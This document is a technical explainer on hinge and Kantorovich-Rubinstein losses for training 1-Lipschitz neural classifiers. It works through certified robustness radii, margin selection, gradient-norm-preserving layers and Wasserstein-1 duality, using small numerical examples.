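# Hinge and Kantorovich-Rubinstein losses for 1-Lipschitz classifiers

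## Background: 1-Lipschitz networks, margins and why the loss matters

A 1-Lipschitz classifier is a neural network whose output cannot change by more than the distance its input moves. The gap between the winning class's score and the next one therefore guarantees a distance within which no change to the input can alter the decision. The size of this gap depends a good deal on the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. The hinge loss with a margin and the Kantorovich-Rubinstein (KR) loss are particularly suited to these networks. The KR loss comes from optimal transport, the theory of how to move one distribution of mass onto another as efficiently as possible. Researchers also combine the two losses in a weighted sum, the hinge-KR loss.

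The guarantee is useful because ordinary image classifiers are easy to fool. Many trained networks change their predicted class under an adversarial perturbation, a change to the input too small to see. Battista Biggio's group described such attacks in 2013. Christian Szegedy's group independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and suggested that it arises because each layer can amplify a small change, and the amplifications multiply. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, makes attacks harder but doesn't guarantee that the network will resist attacks nobody has tried.

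*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares how much computation is needed by methods that do give proofs. Exact verification of a network with ReLU activations (ReLU replaces negative values by zero) is NP-complete, so it does not scale to large networks. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, and its guarantee holds only with a stated probability. A network with a known Lipschitz constant gives a deterministic guarantee from one ordinary evaluation.

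### The Lipschitz constant and how it composes

A function f is L-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs x and z,

‖f(x) − f(z)‖ ≤ L ‖x − z‖,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length. The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest L for which this holds. For f(x) = 3x it is 3. For a linear layer x → Wx + b it is the largest singular value of W, also called the spectral norm, which measures the most that W can stretch any vector; the bias b plays no part. ReLU has constant 1.

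Constants multiply under composition. If f is L₁-Lipschitz and g is L₂-Lipschitz, then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(z))‖ ≤ L₂ ‖f(x) − f(z)‖ ≤ L₂ L₁ ‖x − z‖.

A stack of layers that each have constant at most 1 therefore has constant at most 1, however deep it is.

One could also train a network without constraints and multiply its layers' Lipschitz constants afterwards. The product is a valid upper bound on the network's constant, which Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, describe as quick to compute but typically loose. For example, suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.5, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has spectral norm 2, so the product is 4, but the two layers together return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. In a network trained without any Lipschitz control, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama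 (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, estimated that their layer-by-layer bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard. This is the main reason to build every layer with constant 1 from the start.

Dot-product attention, the core of transformers, cannot be used in a 1-Lipschitz network because it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

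### From a score to a certified radius

With two classes, a network needs a single output f(x), and the prediction is its sign. Suppose a perturbation δ changes the decision at x. Then f(x) and f(x + δ) lie on opposite sides of zero, so they differ by at least |f(x)|. If f is 1-Lipschitz, they also differ by at most ‖δ‖. Hence

‖δ‖ ≥ |f(x)|.

For a 1-Lipschitz classifier f, the distance from x to the decision boundary is at least |f(x)|. If the score is 0.8, no perturbation shorter than 0.8 can change the prediction. With the label y equal to +1 or −1, the signed score y f(x) is positive when the prediction is right, and its value is then the certified radius.

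The radius can be smaller than the true distance to the boundary. For example, if f(x) = 0.5x on the real line, the score at x = 2 is 1, so the radius is 1, but the boundary is 2 away because f rises at only half the permitted rate. The radius equals the distance when f is a signed distance function, meaning that its absolute value is the distance to the boundary and its sign gives the predicted class. Such a function has slope 1 almost everywhere, which is one reason designers of these networks care about using the whole permitted slope.

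With more than two classes the network gives a vector F(x) of scores, one per class. Let t be the winning class and j any other. The difference F_t − F_j is the inner product of F with a vector that has +1 in position t, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2. So if the whole output vector moves by at most ‖δ‖, the difference moves by at most √2 ‖δ‖, and class j cannot overtake class t while √2 ‖δ‖ < F_t − F_j. This gives

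certified radius = (top score − runner-up) / √2.

The condition goes back to Tsuzuku and colleagues. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) proves it for every p-norm, with the constant 2^((p−1)/p) in place of √2.

Some networks satisfy a weaker condition: each output is 1-Lipschitz on its own, but the vector as a whole may not be. Then F_t can fall by ‖δ‖ while F_j rises by ‖δ‖, the difference can shrink by 2 ‖δ‖, and

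certified radius = (top score − runner-up) / 2.

For scores of 3.0, 1.2 and 0.4, the gap between the top two is 1.8. The certified radius is 1.8/√2 ≈ 1.27 if the whole output vector is 1-Lipschitz, and 1.8/2 = 0.90 if only the separate outputs are. Neither divisor can be made smaller in general. For a unit vector u, the outputs u·x and −u·x are each 1-Lipschitz, and their difference changes at rate 2 along u. Dividing both outputs by √2 makes the vector 1-Lipschitz, and the difference then changes at rate √2. Anyone comparing margins across papers has to check which condition each network meets.

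Tsuzuku and colleagues also gave a tighter version that uses the weights of the last layer. If w_t and w_j are the rows that produce the two scores, and everything before the last layer is 1-Lipschitz, F_t − F_j changes at a rate of at most ‖w_t − w_j‖. The radius is then the smallest value of (F_t − F_j)/‖w_t − w_j‖ over the other classes j. The divisor is √2 again when the rows have unit length and are at right angles, and it is smaller when they point in similar directions, which gives a larger radius for the same score difference.

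A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, even if the prediction is wrong. The usual summary figure is therefore certified accuracy at radius e, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least e. Suppose five test images have margins (true-class score minus highest other score) of 1.8, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3, and the whole output vector is 1-Lipschitz. The four correct predictions have radii of 1.27, 0.64, 0.35 and 0.07. Plain accuracy is 80%, certified accuracy at 36/255 (about 0.14, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1) is 60%, and at 0.5 it is 40%. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of inputs that are both classified correctly and safe at that radius, since the true distances to the decision boundary may be longer than the certified ones.

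### Layers that preserve the length of the gradient

Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transpose of each layer's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives. When every layer is 1-Lipschitz, these matrices cannot lengthen a vector, so the gradient can only keep its length or shrink at each layer, and the shrinkage accumulates in a deep network. The resulting function is flatter than it needs to be, so its scores and certificates are smaller.

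ReLU is the usual cause of lost gradient norm. Suppose the gradient arriving at two units is (0.6, 0.8), of length 1, and the second unit is inactive. ReLU passes back (0.6, 0), of length 0.6. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) proposed replacing ReLU with GroupSort, which divides the units into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it outputs the larger and the smaller value of each pair. Its Jacobian permutes entries, so (0.6, 0.8) either stays the same or becomes (0.8, 0.6), and the length stays 1. Orthogonal weight matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I and have all singular values equal to 1, also preserve the gradient's length. A network of orthogonal layers and sorting activations is therefore gradient-norm-preserving.

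The absolute value function shows the difference between sorting and ReLU. A network can compute |x| by mapping x to (x/√2, −x/√2), sorting the pair into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and combining the two values with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2. Every step is 1-Lipschitz, and the output has slope of magnitude 1 everywhere except at zero. With ReLU in place of sorting and both final weights equal to 1/√2, the output is |x|/2. Anil and colleagues proved more generally that a network is linear if its weights have spectral norm at most 1, its activations are nondecreasing and act on one unit at a time, and its gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere.

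They also measured this effect by training networks on a synthetic problem whose best 1-Lipschitz solution scores 1. Three-layer ReLU networks scored 0.51 with 128 input dimensions and 0.46 with 512. Networks that sorted pairs scored 0.87 and 0.72, and networks that sorted whole layers scored 1.00 at both sizes. The problem is hard for ReLU because its best solution has slope 1 almost everywhere. ReLU's disadvantage looks smaller in classification. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, with a permitted Lipschitz constant of 10, the ReLU network's actual constant was nearer 8, while the GroupSort network's was much closer to 10.

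Li and colleagues extended the approach from fully connected layers to convolutional layers, which most image classifiers use. The case against ReLU applies to plain stacks of layers, though. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Murari and others that 1-Lipschitz networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can approximate any scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region even with ReLU.

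### What the constraint does and does not restrict

For classification, the 1-Lipschitz constraint limits the slope of a network's scores but not the shape of its decision boundary. *Pay attention to your loss*, by Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, begins its case with a short argument for this. Any ordinary network g has some finite Lipschitz constant L, so dividing all its scores by L gives a 1-Lipschitz function f = g/L. Dividing every score by the same positive number does not change which is largest, so f makes the same decisions as g. It therefore has the same accuracy and the same true distance to the boundary at every input.

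Béthune and colleagues add a stronger result for two classes. For any classifier whose two decision regions are closed sets, the signed distance function makes the same decisions, and it is 1-Lipschitz with slope 1 almost everywhere. To check this on real networks, they fitted one to the distance function of a Koch snowflake, a nearly fractal outline. They trained another to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images (small photographs in 100 classes) with randomly assigned labels, which have no pattern to learn and so had to be memorised.

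Dividing an ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz, but the resulting certificates, though valid, are tiny. Brau and colleagues give an example with one image from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary ResNet-56, a standard deep network, gives the image a margin of 10.2, which vanishes within a distance of about 0.07. For a 1-Lipschitz network, the margin falls slowly and the certified radius is about 0.24. Rescaling the ResNet would not help. To lose a margin of 10.2 over a distance of 0.07, it must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 10.2/(0.07 × √2), or about 103, so its rescaled margin is at most 0.1 and its certified radius at most 0.07. The example covers only one image, but the arithmetic is general. Larger certificates need a boundary further from the data and a score that rises steeply enough to reflect the distance.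 Whether training finds such a function depends on the loss.

### Cross-entropy with and without the constraint

The standard loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. For two classes it is the average over the training set of

log(1 + exp(−τ y f(x))),

where τ is a scale, usually called the temperature, that defaults to 1 in common software. (Some papers divide by the temperature instead of multiplying by it.) The loss is always positive and approaches zero only as the signed score y f(x) grows without limit.

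Béthune and colleagues illustrate the effect on an unconstrained network with two training points, x = 1 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1, and the model f(x) = Wx. Any positive W classifies both points correctly, with the boundary at 0. The loss, with τ = 1, is 0.313 at W = 1, 0.0067 at W = 5 and 0.000045 at W = 10. It keeps falling as W increases, so no W attains the minimum. In general, for the training loss to approach zero, f must tend to +∞ at some point and to −∞ at another. These points are a fixed distance apart, so the slope between them, and hence the Lipschitz constant, must grow without limit. In an experiment on MNIST, the spectral norm of a convolutional network's weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

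Under the 1-Lipschitz constraint, W in the example can be at most 1, so the lowest possible loss is 0.313, reached at W = 1. More generally, if two points with opposite labels lie a distance d apart, their signed scores add up to at most d, and because the loss curve is convex, their average loss is at least log(1 + exp(−τd/2)). Béthune and colleagues prove that a minimum always exists when the inputs come from a bounded region. The scores cannot grow without limit, because a 1-Lipschitz function with a score larger in absolute value than the region's diameter has the same sign everywhere and misclassifies one whole class.

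A loss stuck well above zero can look like a sign of a weak network, and Béthune and colleagues suggest that this is partly why 1-Lipschitz networks got a reputation for poor expressiveness. The more consequential issue is which function attains the minimum. Near zero the loss is almost a straight line,

log 2 − τ y f(x)/2 + terms of order τ² f(x)²,

and a 1-Lipschitz network's scores tend to be small, since they are bounded by distances in the input space. Along a straight line, an extra bit of margin on a point that is already safe lowers the loss by as much as the same progress on a misclassified point. The slope of the loss makes this concrete. Take one correct and one misclassified point, both with scores of size 0.24, the radius in the CIFAR-10 example. At τ = 1 the slope is 0.44 for the correct point and 0.56 for the misclassified one, so the error counts for only 27% more. At τ =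 20 it counts for about 120 times more. With the default scale, then, training will often give up some points if that widens the margins of many others. Béthune and colleagues saw this on a toy problem in which each class had a large cluster and a small one. At low τ the trained network ignored the small clusters as if they were noise.

Raising the cross-entropy scale τ has the same effect on the loss as allowing a larger Lipschitz constant, because only the product τ f(x) enters the formula. The certificates still come from f, so a larger τ does not by itself increase them. When the cross-entropy scale or the hinge margin was tuned, a small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network reached 88.2% plain validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 without residual connections, batch normalisation or dropout. The same tuning trades plain accuracy against certified accuracy. Cross-entropy therefore has an implicit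 parameter that sets how much weight training gives to errors relative to margins. The hinge loss makes this parameter explicit, since it is zero once the margin reaches a chosen value. The KR loss is linear and has no such cut-off.

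## What can be derived about the hinge loss with a margin

The hinge loss measures how far an input's margin falls short of a chosen value m, and it is zero when the margin is at least m. On a 1-Lipschitz network, m is a distance, so we can use simple algebra to relate the value of the loss to the certificates and to find which certificates the loss cannot improve.

### The loss and its gradient

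For two classes, with one output f(x) and a label y of +1 or −1, the loss is

max(0, m − y f(x)).

With m = 0.5, an input with signed score 0.8 has a loss of 0, an input with 0.3 has a loss of 0.2, and a misclassified input with −0.24 has a loss of 0.74. The derivative of the loss with respect to f(x) is −y when the signed score is below m and 0 when it is above. At m the curve has a corner, and training can use either value.

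Each input therefore contributes either the full slope of the hinge loss or no gradient. In a gradient-norm-preserving network, an input that scores just below m and a badly misclassified one both pass back a gradient of length 1. Cross-entropy at its default scale weights a misclassified input with a score of −0.24 about 27% more than a correctly classified one with a score of 0.24. The hinge loss weights the two equally if m is above 0.24 and gives the correct one no weight if m is below 0.24.

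With more than two classes there are two common versions. Write F_t for the score of the true class. The runner-up form, after Koby Crammer and Yoram Singer, compares it only with the highest wrong score:

max(0, m − (F_t − max over j ≠ t of F_j)).

The summed form, after Jason Weston and Chris Watkins, adds up the shortfall against every wrong class:

sum over j ≠ t of max(0, m − (F_t − F_j)).

Suppose the scores are 3.0, 1.2 and 0.4, the first class is correct, and m = 3. The true class leads the other two by 1.8 and 2.6, which fall short of the margin by 1.2 and 0.4. The runner-up form gives a loss of 1.2 and the summed form gives 1.6. Their gradients with respect to the three scores are (−1, 1, 0) and (−2, 1, 1).

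If k wrong classes come within m of the true class, the summed form has gradient −k on the true score and +1 on each of those k scores. This gradient has length √(k² + k), compared with √2 for the runner-up form. Early in training on a ten-class problem, all nine wrong classes may be too close, which gives lengths of about 9.5 and 1.4. The summed form's gradient then shrinks as fewer wrong classes remain within m. The summed form is always at least as large as the runner-up form, and both are zero for exactly the inputs with a margin of at least m, so everything below about zero loss applies to both.

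### From support vector machines to 1-Lipschitz networks

The loss comes from the support vector machine, a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b that Boser, Guyon and Vapnik introduced in 1992. The distance from x to the decision boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖. Training minimises ‖w‖ subject to y f(x) ≥ 1 at every training point, which keeps each point at least 1/‖w‖ from the boundary. Real classes often overlap, so the usual "soft" version lets y f(x) fall below 1 and adds each shortfall, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), to the objective. This shortfall is the hinge loss with m = 1.

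For a linear function, ‖w‖ is the Lipschitz constant. Von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, used this to extend the method to any space with a distance d, such as text strings under edit distance, where there is no w. Their classifier minimises the Lipschitz constant L(f) subject to y f(x) ≥ 1 at the training points. If s is a point on the boundary, where f(s) = 0, then every training point x satisfies

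1 ≤ |f(x) − f(s)| ≤ L(f) d(x, s),

so x is at least 1/L(f) from the boundary. The soft version minimises the hinge loss plus λL(f), for some weight λ. To connect this with ordinary margins, they mapped the space into a larger vector space without changing any distance. There each Lipschitz function becomes a linear one whose norm is L(f), and the separating hyperplane has margin 1/L(f). If f may only be linear, the method gives back the support vector machine. With no restriction on f, one solution is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns each input the label of the closest training point.

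Computation remained a problem. *Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer, 2013) later gave an algorithm whose running time and accuracy depend on the doubling dimension of the data, a measure of how many half-size balls it takes to cover a ball.

Von Luxburg and Bousquet keep the required score at 1 and make L small. Training a 1-Lipschitz network keeps L at 1 and sets the required score to m. These are the same problem in different units. If f has Lipschitz constant 1/m, then g = m f is 1-Lipschitz, and

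max(0, 1 − y f(x)) = (1/m) max(0, m − y g(x)).

Anil and colleagues applied the summed form of the loss to gradient-norm-preserving networks. They trained on MNIST and measured perturbations by the largest change to any single pixel (the L∞ norm). Their networks had a Lipschitz constant of K = 1000 in that norm, and they set the margin to 1000a, with a equal to 0.1 or 0.3. Multiplying both the scores and the margin by K only multiplies the loss by K, so this is equivalent to training a 1-Lipschitz network with m = a. They found this approach more effective than the margin training of Tsuzuku and colleagues.

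Their paper also requires the margin to exceed Kε/2 for robustness to perturbations of size ε. This condition is too weak by a factor of four. For the L∞ norm, the constant in the general theorem of Li and colleagues is 2, so the margin has to exceed 2Kε. A margin of 1000a then certifies a radius of a/2, which is 0.05 or 0.15 for the two settings, whereas the printed condition would give 0.2 or 0.6.

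Li and colleagues moved to convolutional networks and Euclidean distance, with m set to 0.7071 for CIFAR-10 and 2.12 for MNIST. They describe their loss only in words, as a "first-order, multi-class, hinge loss". They most likely mean the summed form again, since software libraries use the name that way. For example, the documentation for *multi_margin_loss* in BrainPy, a Python library for brain modelling, defines the multi-class hinge loss as the sum over wrong classes, with an exponent p that defaults to 1. "First-order" would then mean p = 1. The runner-up form would give zero loss on the same inputs, so the conversions below hold for their margins under either form.

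### Why m is a distance

Maximising the margin makes sense when the Lipschitz constant is constrained, as *Designing Stable Neural Networks using Convex Analysis and ODEs* (2023) notes in choosing a multi-class hinge loss over cross-entropy for CIFAR-10. Without the constraint, a margin of m does not guarantee any particular distance from the decision boundary. Suppose an ordinary network classifies every training input correctly and its smallest margin is 0.01. For any m, multiplying the weights and biases of its last layer by 100m raises the smallest margin to m and reduces the hinge loss to zero, but the decisions and each input's distance from the boundary stay the same.

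A 1-Lipschitz network cannot rescale its scores upwards in this way once it uses its full slope. If its whole output vector is 1-Lipschitz, the certified radius is the margin divided by √2, so

the hinge loss is zero exactly when the input is classified correctly with a certified radius of at least m/√2.

A 1-Lipschitz classifier needs a margin of √2 ε to target a radius of ε. For a network with Lipschitz constant L, Brau and colleagues write the loss as max(0, L√2 ε − m), where m is the network's margin.

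The factor depends on the design of the last layer. In *Achieving Robustness in Classification Using Optimal Transport with Hinge Regularization*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2021) normalise the weights of each output separately, so each score is 1-Lipschitz on its own and the needed margin is 2e. With two classes and a single output, the needed margin is e.

| Network | Needed margin | Radius 36/255 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.5 |
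|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, one 1-Lipschitz output | e | 0.14 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Whole output vector 1-Lipschitz | √2 e | 0.20 | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| Each output 1-Lipschitz separately | 2e | 0.28 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

Li and colleagues thus used margins of √2 × 1.5 on MNIST and √2 × 0.5 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST they tested at a radius of 1.58, which needs a margin of 2.23. An input can have zero loss and still fail this test, because zero loss guarantees only a radius of 1.5. On CIFAR-10 they tested at a radius of 36/255, so their margin was about 3.5 times what they needed.

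These figures are in units of input distance, so they depend on how the inputs are scaled. Li and colleagues kept pixel values between 0 and 1. If a pipeline divides every pixel value by 0.25, all distances become four times as large, and the margin must also be four times as large to correspond to the same change to the image.

### Why m is often set above the needed margin

If the hinge margin m equals the needed margin c, a low average loss guarantees very little about certified accuracy, even though the loss is zero exactly for the inputs that count towards it.

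Let c = 0.20, the value for radius 36/255, and compare two networks on ten inputs. Network A gives every input a margin of 0.19. Network B gives nine inputs a margin of 0.50 and one a margin of 0.10. With m = 0.20, A has a loss of 0.01 on each input and B has a loss of 0.10 on one input, so both have a mean loss of 0.01. A certifies none of the inputs at the target radius, while B certifies 90%. Moving A's margins closer to 0.20 while keeping them below it would make its mean loss arbitrarily small, but its certified accuracy would still be zero.

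Raising m above c fixes this. An input that is wrong or uncertified has a margin of at most c, so its hinge loss is at least m − c. If a share q of the inputs is like this, the mean loss is at least q(m − c), and therefore

q ≤ (mean hinge loss) / (m − c).

The share of inputs that are wrong or uncertified is at most the mean loss divided by m − c, where c is the needed margin. The divisor is c when m = 2c, and zero when m = c, which gives no bound. In the example, where c = 0.20, setting m = 0.40 gives A a mean loss of 0.21 and B a mean loss of 0.03. The bound for B is 0.03/0.20, or 15%, and the true share is 10%. The bound for A is 105%, which is uninformative, but the loss now clearly separates the two networks. The same bound holds for the summed form of the loss, because it is at least as large as the runner-up form.

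This is the usual argument that the hinge loss bounds the error rate, with the threshold raised from 0 to c. When c = 0, the share of errors is at most the mean loss divided by m. A larger m increases both the divisor and the loss of every input below m, so the bound does not keep improving. In the CIFAR-10 setting of Li and colleagues, the divisor is 0.71 − 0.20 = 0.51. Their MNIST margin was too small for the inequality to give a bound.

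The bound applies to the inputs being averaged, which during training are the training set. For two classes and inputs from a bounded region, Béthune and colleagues prove that the lowest training loss a 1-Lipschitz function can reach converges to the lowest expected loss as the training set grows. The proof covers any Lipschitz loss, including the hinge loss. It gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't establish how many images are enough.

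Béthune and colleagues also show how m limits what a classifier can memorise. Suppose the classifier answers +1 where f(x) ≥ m and −1 where f(x) ≤ −m, and abstains in between. Because f is 1-Lipschitz, two points with opposite answers must be at least 2m apart. A set of points can therefore take every possible labelling only if all its points are at least 2m from one another, and a bounded region has room for only finitely many such points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that can take every labelling, and when it is finite, enough data guarantees learning. But it grows like (1/m)ⁿ in n dimensions, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. The result supports a preference for larger margins, but the VC dimension is far too large to explain why training on 50,000 images works.

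### Inputs past the margin

Once an input's margin exceeds m, its loss and gradient are zero, so training does nothing further to widen its certificate. Serrurier and colleagues describe this as a limitation of using the hinge loss alone.

Suppose there is one negative example at x = −5 and one positive example at x = 5 on the real line, with m = 1. The function f(x) = x has zero loss and gives both points a certificate of 5, the largest value they can both have. The function f(x) = x/5 also has zero loss, but its certificates are only 1. The function f(x) = x − 4 has zero loss too, although its boundary is only 1 away from the positive example. Training stops if it reaches any of these functions. Zero loss guarantees f(x) = x between the two points only when m = 5.

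The support vector machine avoids this because its objective also contains ‖w‖, and minimizing ‖w‖ widens the margin even after every point has met the constraint. In a 1-Lipschitz network the Lipschitz constant is fixed, so no similar term widens the margin, and m alone determines how far training goes. Real inputs lie at different distances from the other class, so a value of m that suits the closest pairs leaves the distant inputs with smaller certificates than they could have.

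### Margins that are too large

The bound that kept cross-entropy above zero also applies to the hinge loss. The signed scores of a positive example x and a negative example z add up to at most ‖x − z‖, so both can reach the margin m only if 2m ≤ ‖x − z‖. Therefore, no 1-Lipschitz function can meet a margin larger than half the distance between the classes.

Any smaller margin is attainable. Let d₊(x) and d₋(x) be the distances from x to the nearest positive and nearest negative training point, and set

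f(x) = (d₋(x) − d₊(x)) / 2.

Each distance is 1-Lipschitz, so half their difference is too. At a positive point d₊ is 0, so the score is half the distance to the nearest negative point. The sign of this function is the nearest-neighbour rule, which is why that rule solves the problem of von Luxburg and Bousquet. With more classes and a 1-Lipschitz output vector, m is at most ‖x − z‖/√2 by the same argument, which again gives a certified radius of half the distance between x and z.

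What happens beyond the limit depends on how far beyond it m is. Suppose a positive and a negative example lie a distance D apart, and f rises at full slope between them. Their signed scores are then s and D − s for some s, depending on where the boundary falls. As long as neither score exceeds m, the two losses add up to

(m − s) + (m − D + s) = 2m − D,

and s has dropped out. With D = 1 and m = 0.8, the total is 0.6 for every s between 0.2 and 0.8, and both examples are classified correctly throughout that range. With m = 3, the total is 5 for every s between −2 and 3. That range includes functions that misclassify one of the two examples, and they have exactly the same loss as the function with the boundary halfway between. Once m exceeds the distance between the examples, this pair gives training no reason to classify both correctly.

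A dataset contains pairs at many distances, so any single m will be too large for some pairs and small for others. Béthune and colleagues treat m as a control on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Su, Byeon and Huang (2021) describe it the same way in *Scaling-up Diverse Orthogonal Convolutional Networks with a Paraunitary Framework*. For each model, they tried nine values of m from 0.001 to 0.5 and kept the one with the best robust accuracy.

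In the extreme case m exceeds every score the network gives. The maximum in the formula then never takes the value zero, and the loss for each input is just m − y f(x). If the two classes are equally common, the mean loss is

m + ½ (mean score on the negative class − mean score on the positive class).

The bracket is the KR loss, so minimising the hinge loss is now the same as minimising the KR loss. Serrurier and colleagues note this equivalence and say it leads to a weak classifier. A margin as large as the diameter of the input region is always enough for the equivalence, since a 1-Lipschitz function that takes both signs on the region cannot have a larger score there. For CIFAR-10 images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the diameter of the cube is √3072, or about 55, but real images have much smaller scores, so a margin well below 55 is enough. With several equally common classes, the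 summed form becomes a constant plus a multiple of a sum of KR losses, one for each class against all the others.

When the classes are imbalanced and m is very large, minimizing the loss can lead the network to predict the majority class for every input. Suppose 60% of the inputs are positive. Adding 1 to every score lowers the loss by 1 on the positive inputs and raises it by 1 on the negative ones, so the mean falls by 0.2. Shifting the scores further keeps lowering the loss until positive inputs start to reach m, and by then every input may have a positive score.

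## What can be derived about the Kantorovich-Rubinstein loss alone

The KR loss is the mean score on the negative class minus the mean score on the positive class. Its lowest possible value among 1-Lipschitz functions is minus the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two classes. This explains both why the loss gives large certificates and why it can classify badly.

### The distance as a transport problem

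Treat the positive class P as a pile of earth with total mass 1, and the negative class Q as a hole of the same size. A transport plan π says how much mass π(x, z) goes from each positive point x to each negative point z. It has to use up the whole pile and fill the whole hole. Its cost is

sum over x and z of π(x, z) ‖x − z‖,

which is the average distance travelled, since the total mass is 1. The Wasserstein-1 distance W₁(P, Q) is the cost of the cheapest plan.

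Suppose the positives lie at 0 and 4 on the real line and the negatives at 3 and 7, each with mass ½. Sending 0 to 3 and 4 to 7 moves the mass an average distance of 3. Sending 0 to 7 and 4 to 3 moves it an average distance of (7 + 1)/2 = 4. The first plan is optimal, so W₁ = 3.

A transport plan may split the mass at a point. With one positive at 0 and two negatives at −1 and 1, half of the mass must go to each negative. Gaspard Monge's original version of the problem sent each point to a single destination, so it has no solution here. *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?* (Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev, 2022) presents Kantorovich's formulation as the relaxation that removes this obstacle.

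### Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality

The duality theorem states that

W₁(P, Q) = max over 1-Lipschitz f of (mean of f on P − mean of f on Q).

The bracket is the KR loss with its sign reversed, so minimising the KR loss over 1-Lipschitz functions amounts to computing W₁.

One direction takes a single line. A plan π moves all of the positive mass onto all of the negative mass, so both means can be written as sums over π. For any 1-Lipschitz f,

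mean of f on P − mean of f on Q = sum of π(x, z) (f(x) − f(z)) ≤ sum of π(x, z) ‖x − z‖.

Every 1-Lipschitz function therefore gives a lower bound on W₁, and every transport plan gives an upper bound. In the four-point example, f(x) = −x has mean −2 on the positives and −5 on the negatives, a difference of 3. The first plan moves mass an average distance of 3, so the two bounds are equal and both the function and the plan are optimal.

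The other direction has to show that some function closes the gap. For finitely many points, finding the cheapest plan is a linear programme. Let positive point xᵢ have mass pᵢ and negative point zⱼ have mass qⱼ. The dual programme gives each positive point a number uᵢ and each negative point a number vⱼ, and maximises

sum of pᵢ uᵢ + sum of qⱼ vⱼ, subject to uᵢ + vⱼ ≤ ‖xᵢ − zⱼ‖ for every i and j.

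Linear programming duality guarantees that the best value equals the cost of the cheapest plan, W₁. It remains to turn the two lists of numbers into one 1-Lipschitz function. Define

f(x) = min over j of (‖x − zⱼ‖ − vⱼ).

This is a minimum of 1-Lipschitz functions, so it is 1-Lipschitz. At xᵢ, the constraint makes every term at least uᵢ, so f(xᵢ) ≥ uᵢ. At zⱼ, the j-th term is −vⱼ, so f(zⱼ) ≤ −vⱼ. The difference of the two means is therefore at least the dual value, W₁, and it cannot exceed W₁ by the easy direction. The theorem also holds for continuous distributions, but the proof needs more analysis.

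### Potentials and their gradients

A potential is a 1-Lipschitz function that reaches the maximum. For a potential f and a cheapest plan π, the inequality in the easy direction becomes an equality. No single term f(x) − f(z) can exceed ‖x − z‖, so each term must equal it wherever the plan moves mass:

f(x) − f(z) = ‖x − z‖ for every matched pair.

Conversely, Korotin and colleagues prove that if a 1-Lipschitz function and a plan satisfy this equation, the function is a potential and the plan is optimal.

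The second property follows from the first. Between a negative point z and its matched positive point x, f rises by ‖x − z‖ over a segment of that length. Its slope can never exceed 1, so it must be 1 along the whole segment. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) uses this to find the gradient. Let v be the unit vector pointing from z to x. The slope of f along v is 1, and the gradient of a 1-Lipschitz function has length at most 1. The only vector of length at most 1 whose component along v is 1 is v itself, so the gradient is v.

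This holds on the segments between matched points, and a potential may be flatter elsewhere. In the four-point example, the plan matches 0 with 3 and 4 with 7. The slope between 3 and 4 does not affect the KR loss, so a function that is level there has the same loss as one that rises at slope 1. Mass that stays in place because the two classes overlap does not constrain the slope either. The gradient can also fail to exist at the end of a segment. In an example from Korotin and colleagues, all the positive mass is at 0 and all the negative mass is at 1. The function −max(x, 0) is then a potential, but it has a corner at 0.

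A network can have slope 1 along these segments only if its layers do not shrink the gradient during backpropagation. Gradient-norm-preserving networks meet this condition by design. For example, when the positives are at −1 and 1 and the negatives are at 0, W₁ is 1 and the potential is |x|. A sorting network computes |x| exactly, while the ReLU version in the background section gives |x|/2 and reaches only half of W₁. Anil and colleagues also prove that if a network has weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1 and slope 1 almost everywhere, each matrix can be replaced by one whose singular values are all 1 without changing the function. Requiring orthogonal weights therefore excludes none of the functions these networks can compute.

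Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region, provided the weight matrices have rows of length 1 in the first layer and rows whose absolute values sum to at most 1 in later layers. They left the case of spectral-norm constraints open, though they had not found a function that such networks failed to fit. *Active Learning for Regression based on Wasserstein distance and GroupSort Neural Networks* (2024) infers from the approximation result that a search over GroupSort networks alone can recover W₁, though the networks may have to grow in depth and size.

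### Without the constraint there is no minimum

Multiplying f by 10 multiplies the KR loss by 10, so if any function gives the positives a higher mean than the negatives, scaling it up drives the loss towards −∞. With one positive at 1, one negative at −1 and f(x) = Wx, the loss is −2W, which has no minimum. Cross-entropy on an unconstrained network also has no minimum, but it levels off towards zero, while the KR loss keeps falling at a constant rate. Béthune and colleagues list the KR loss as diverging during training.

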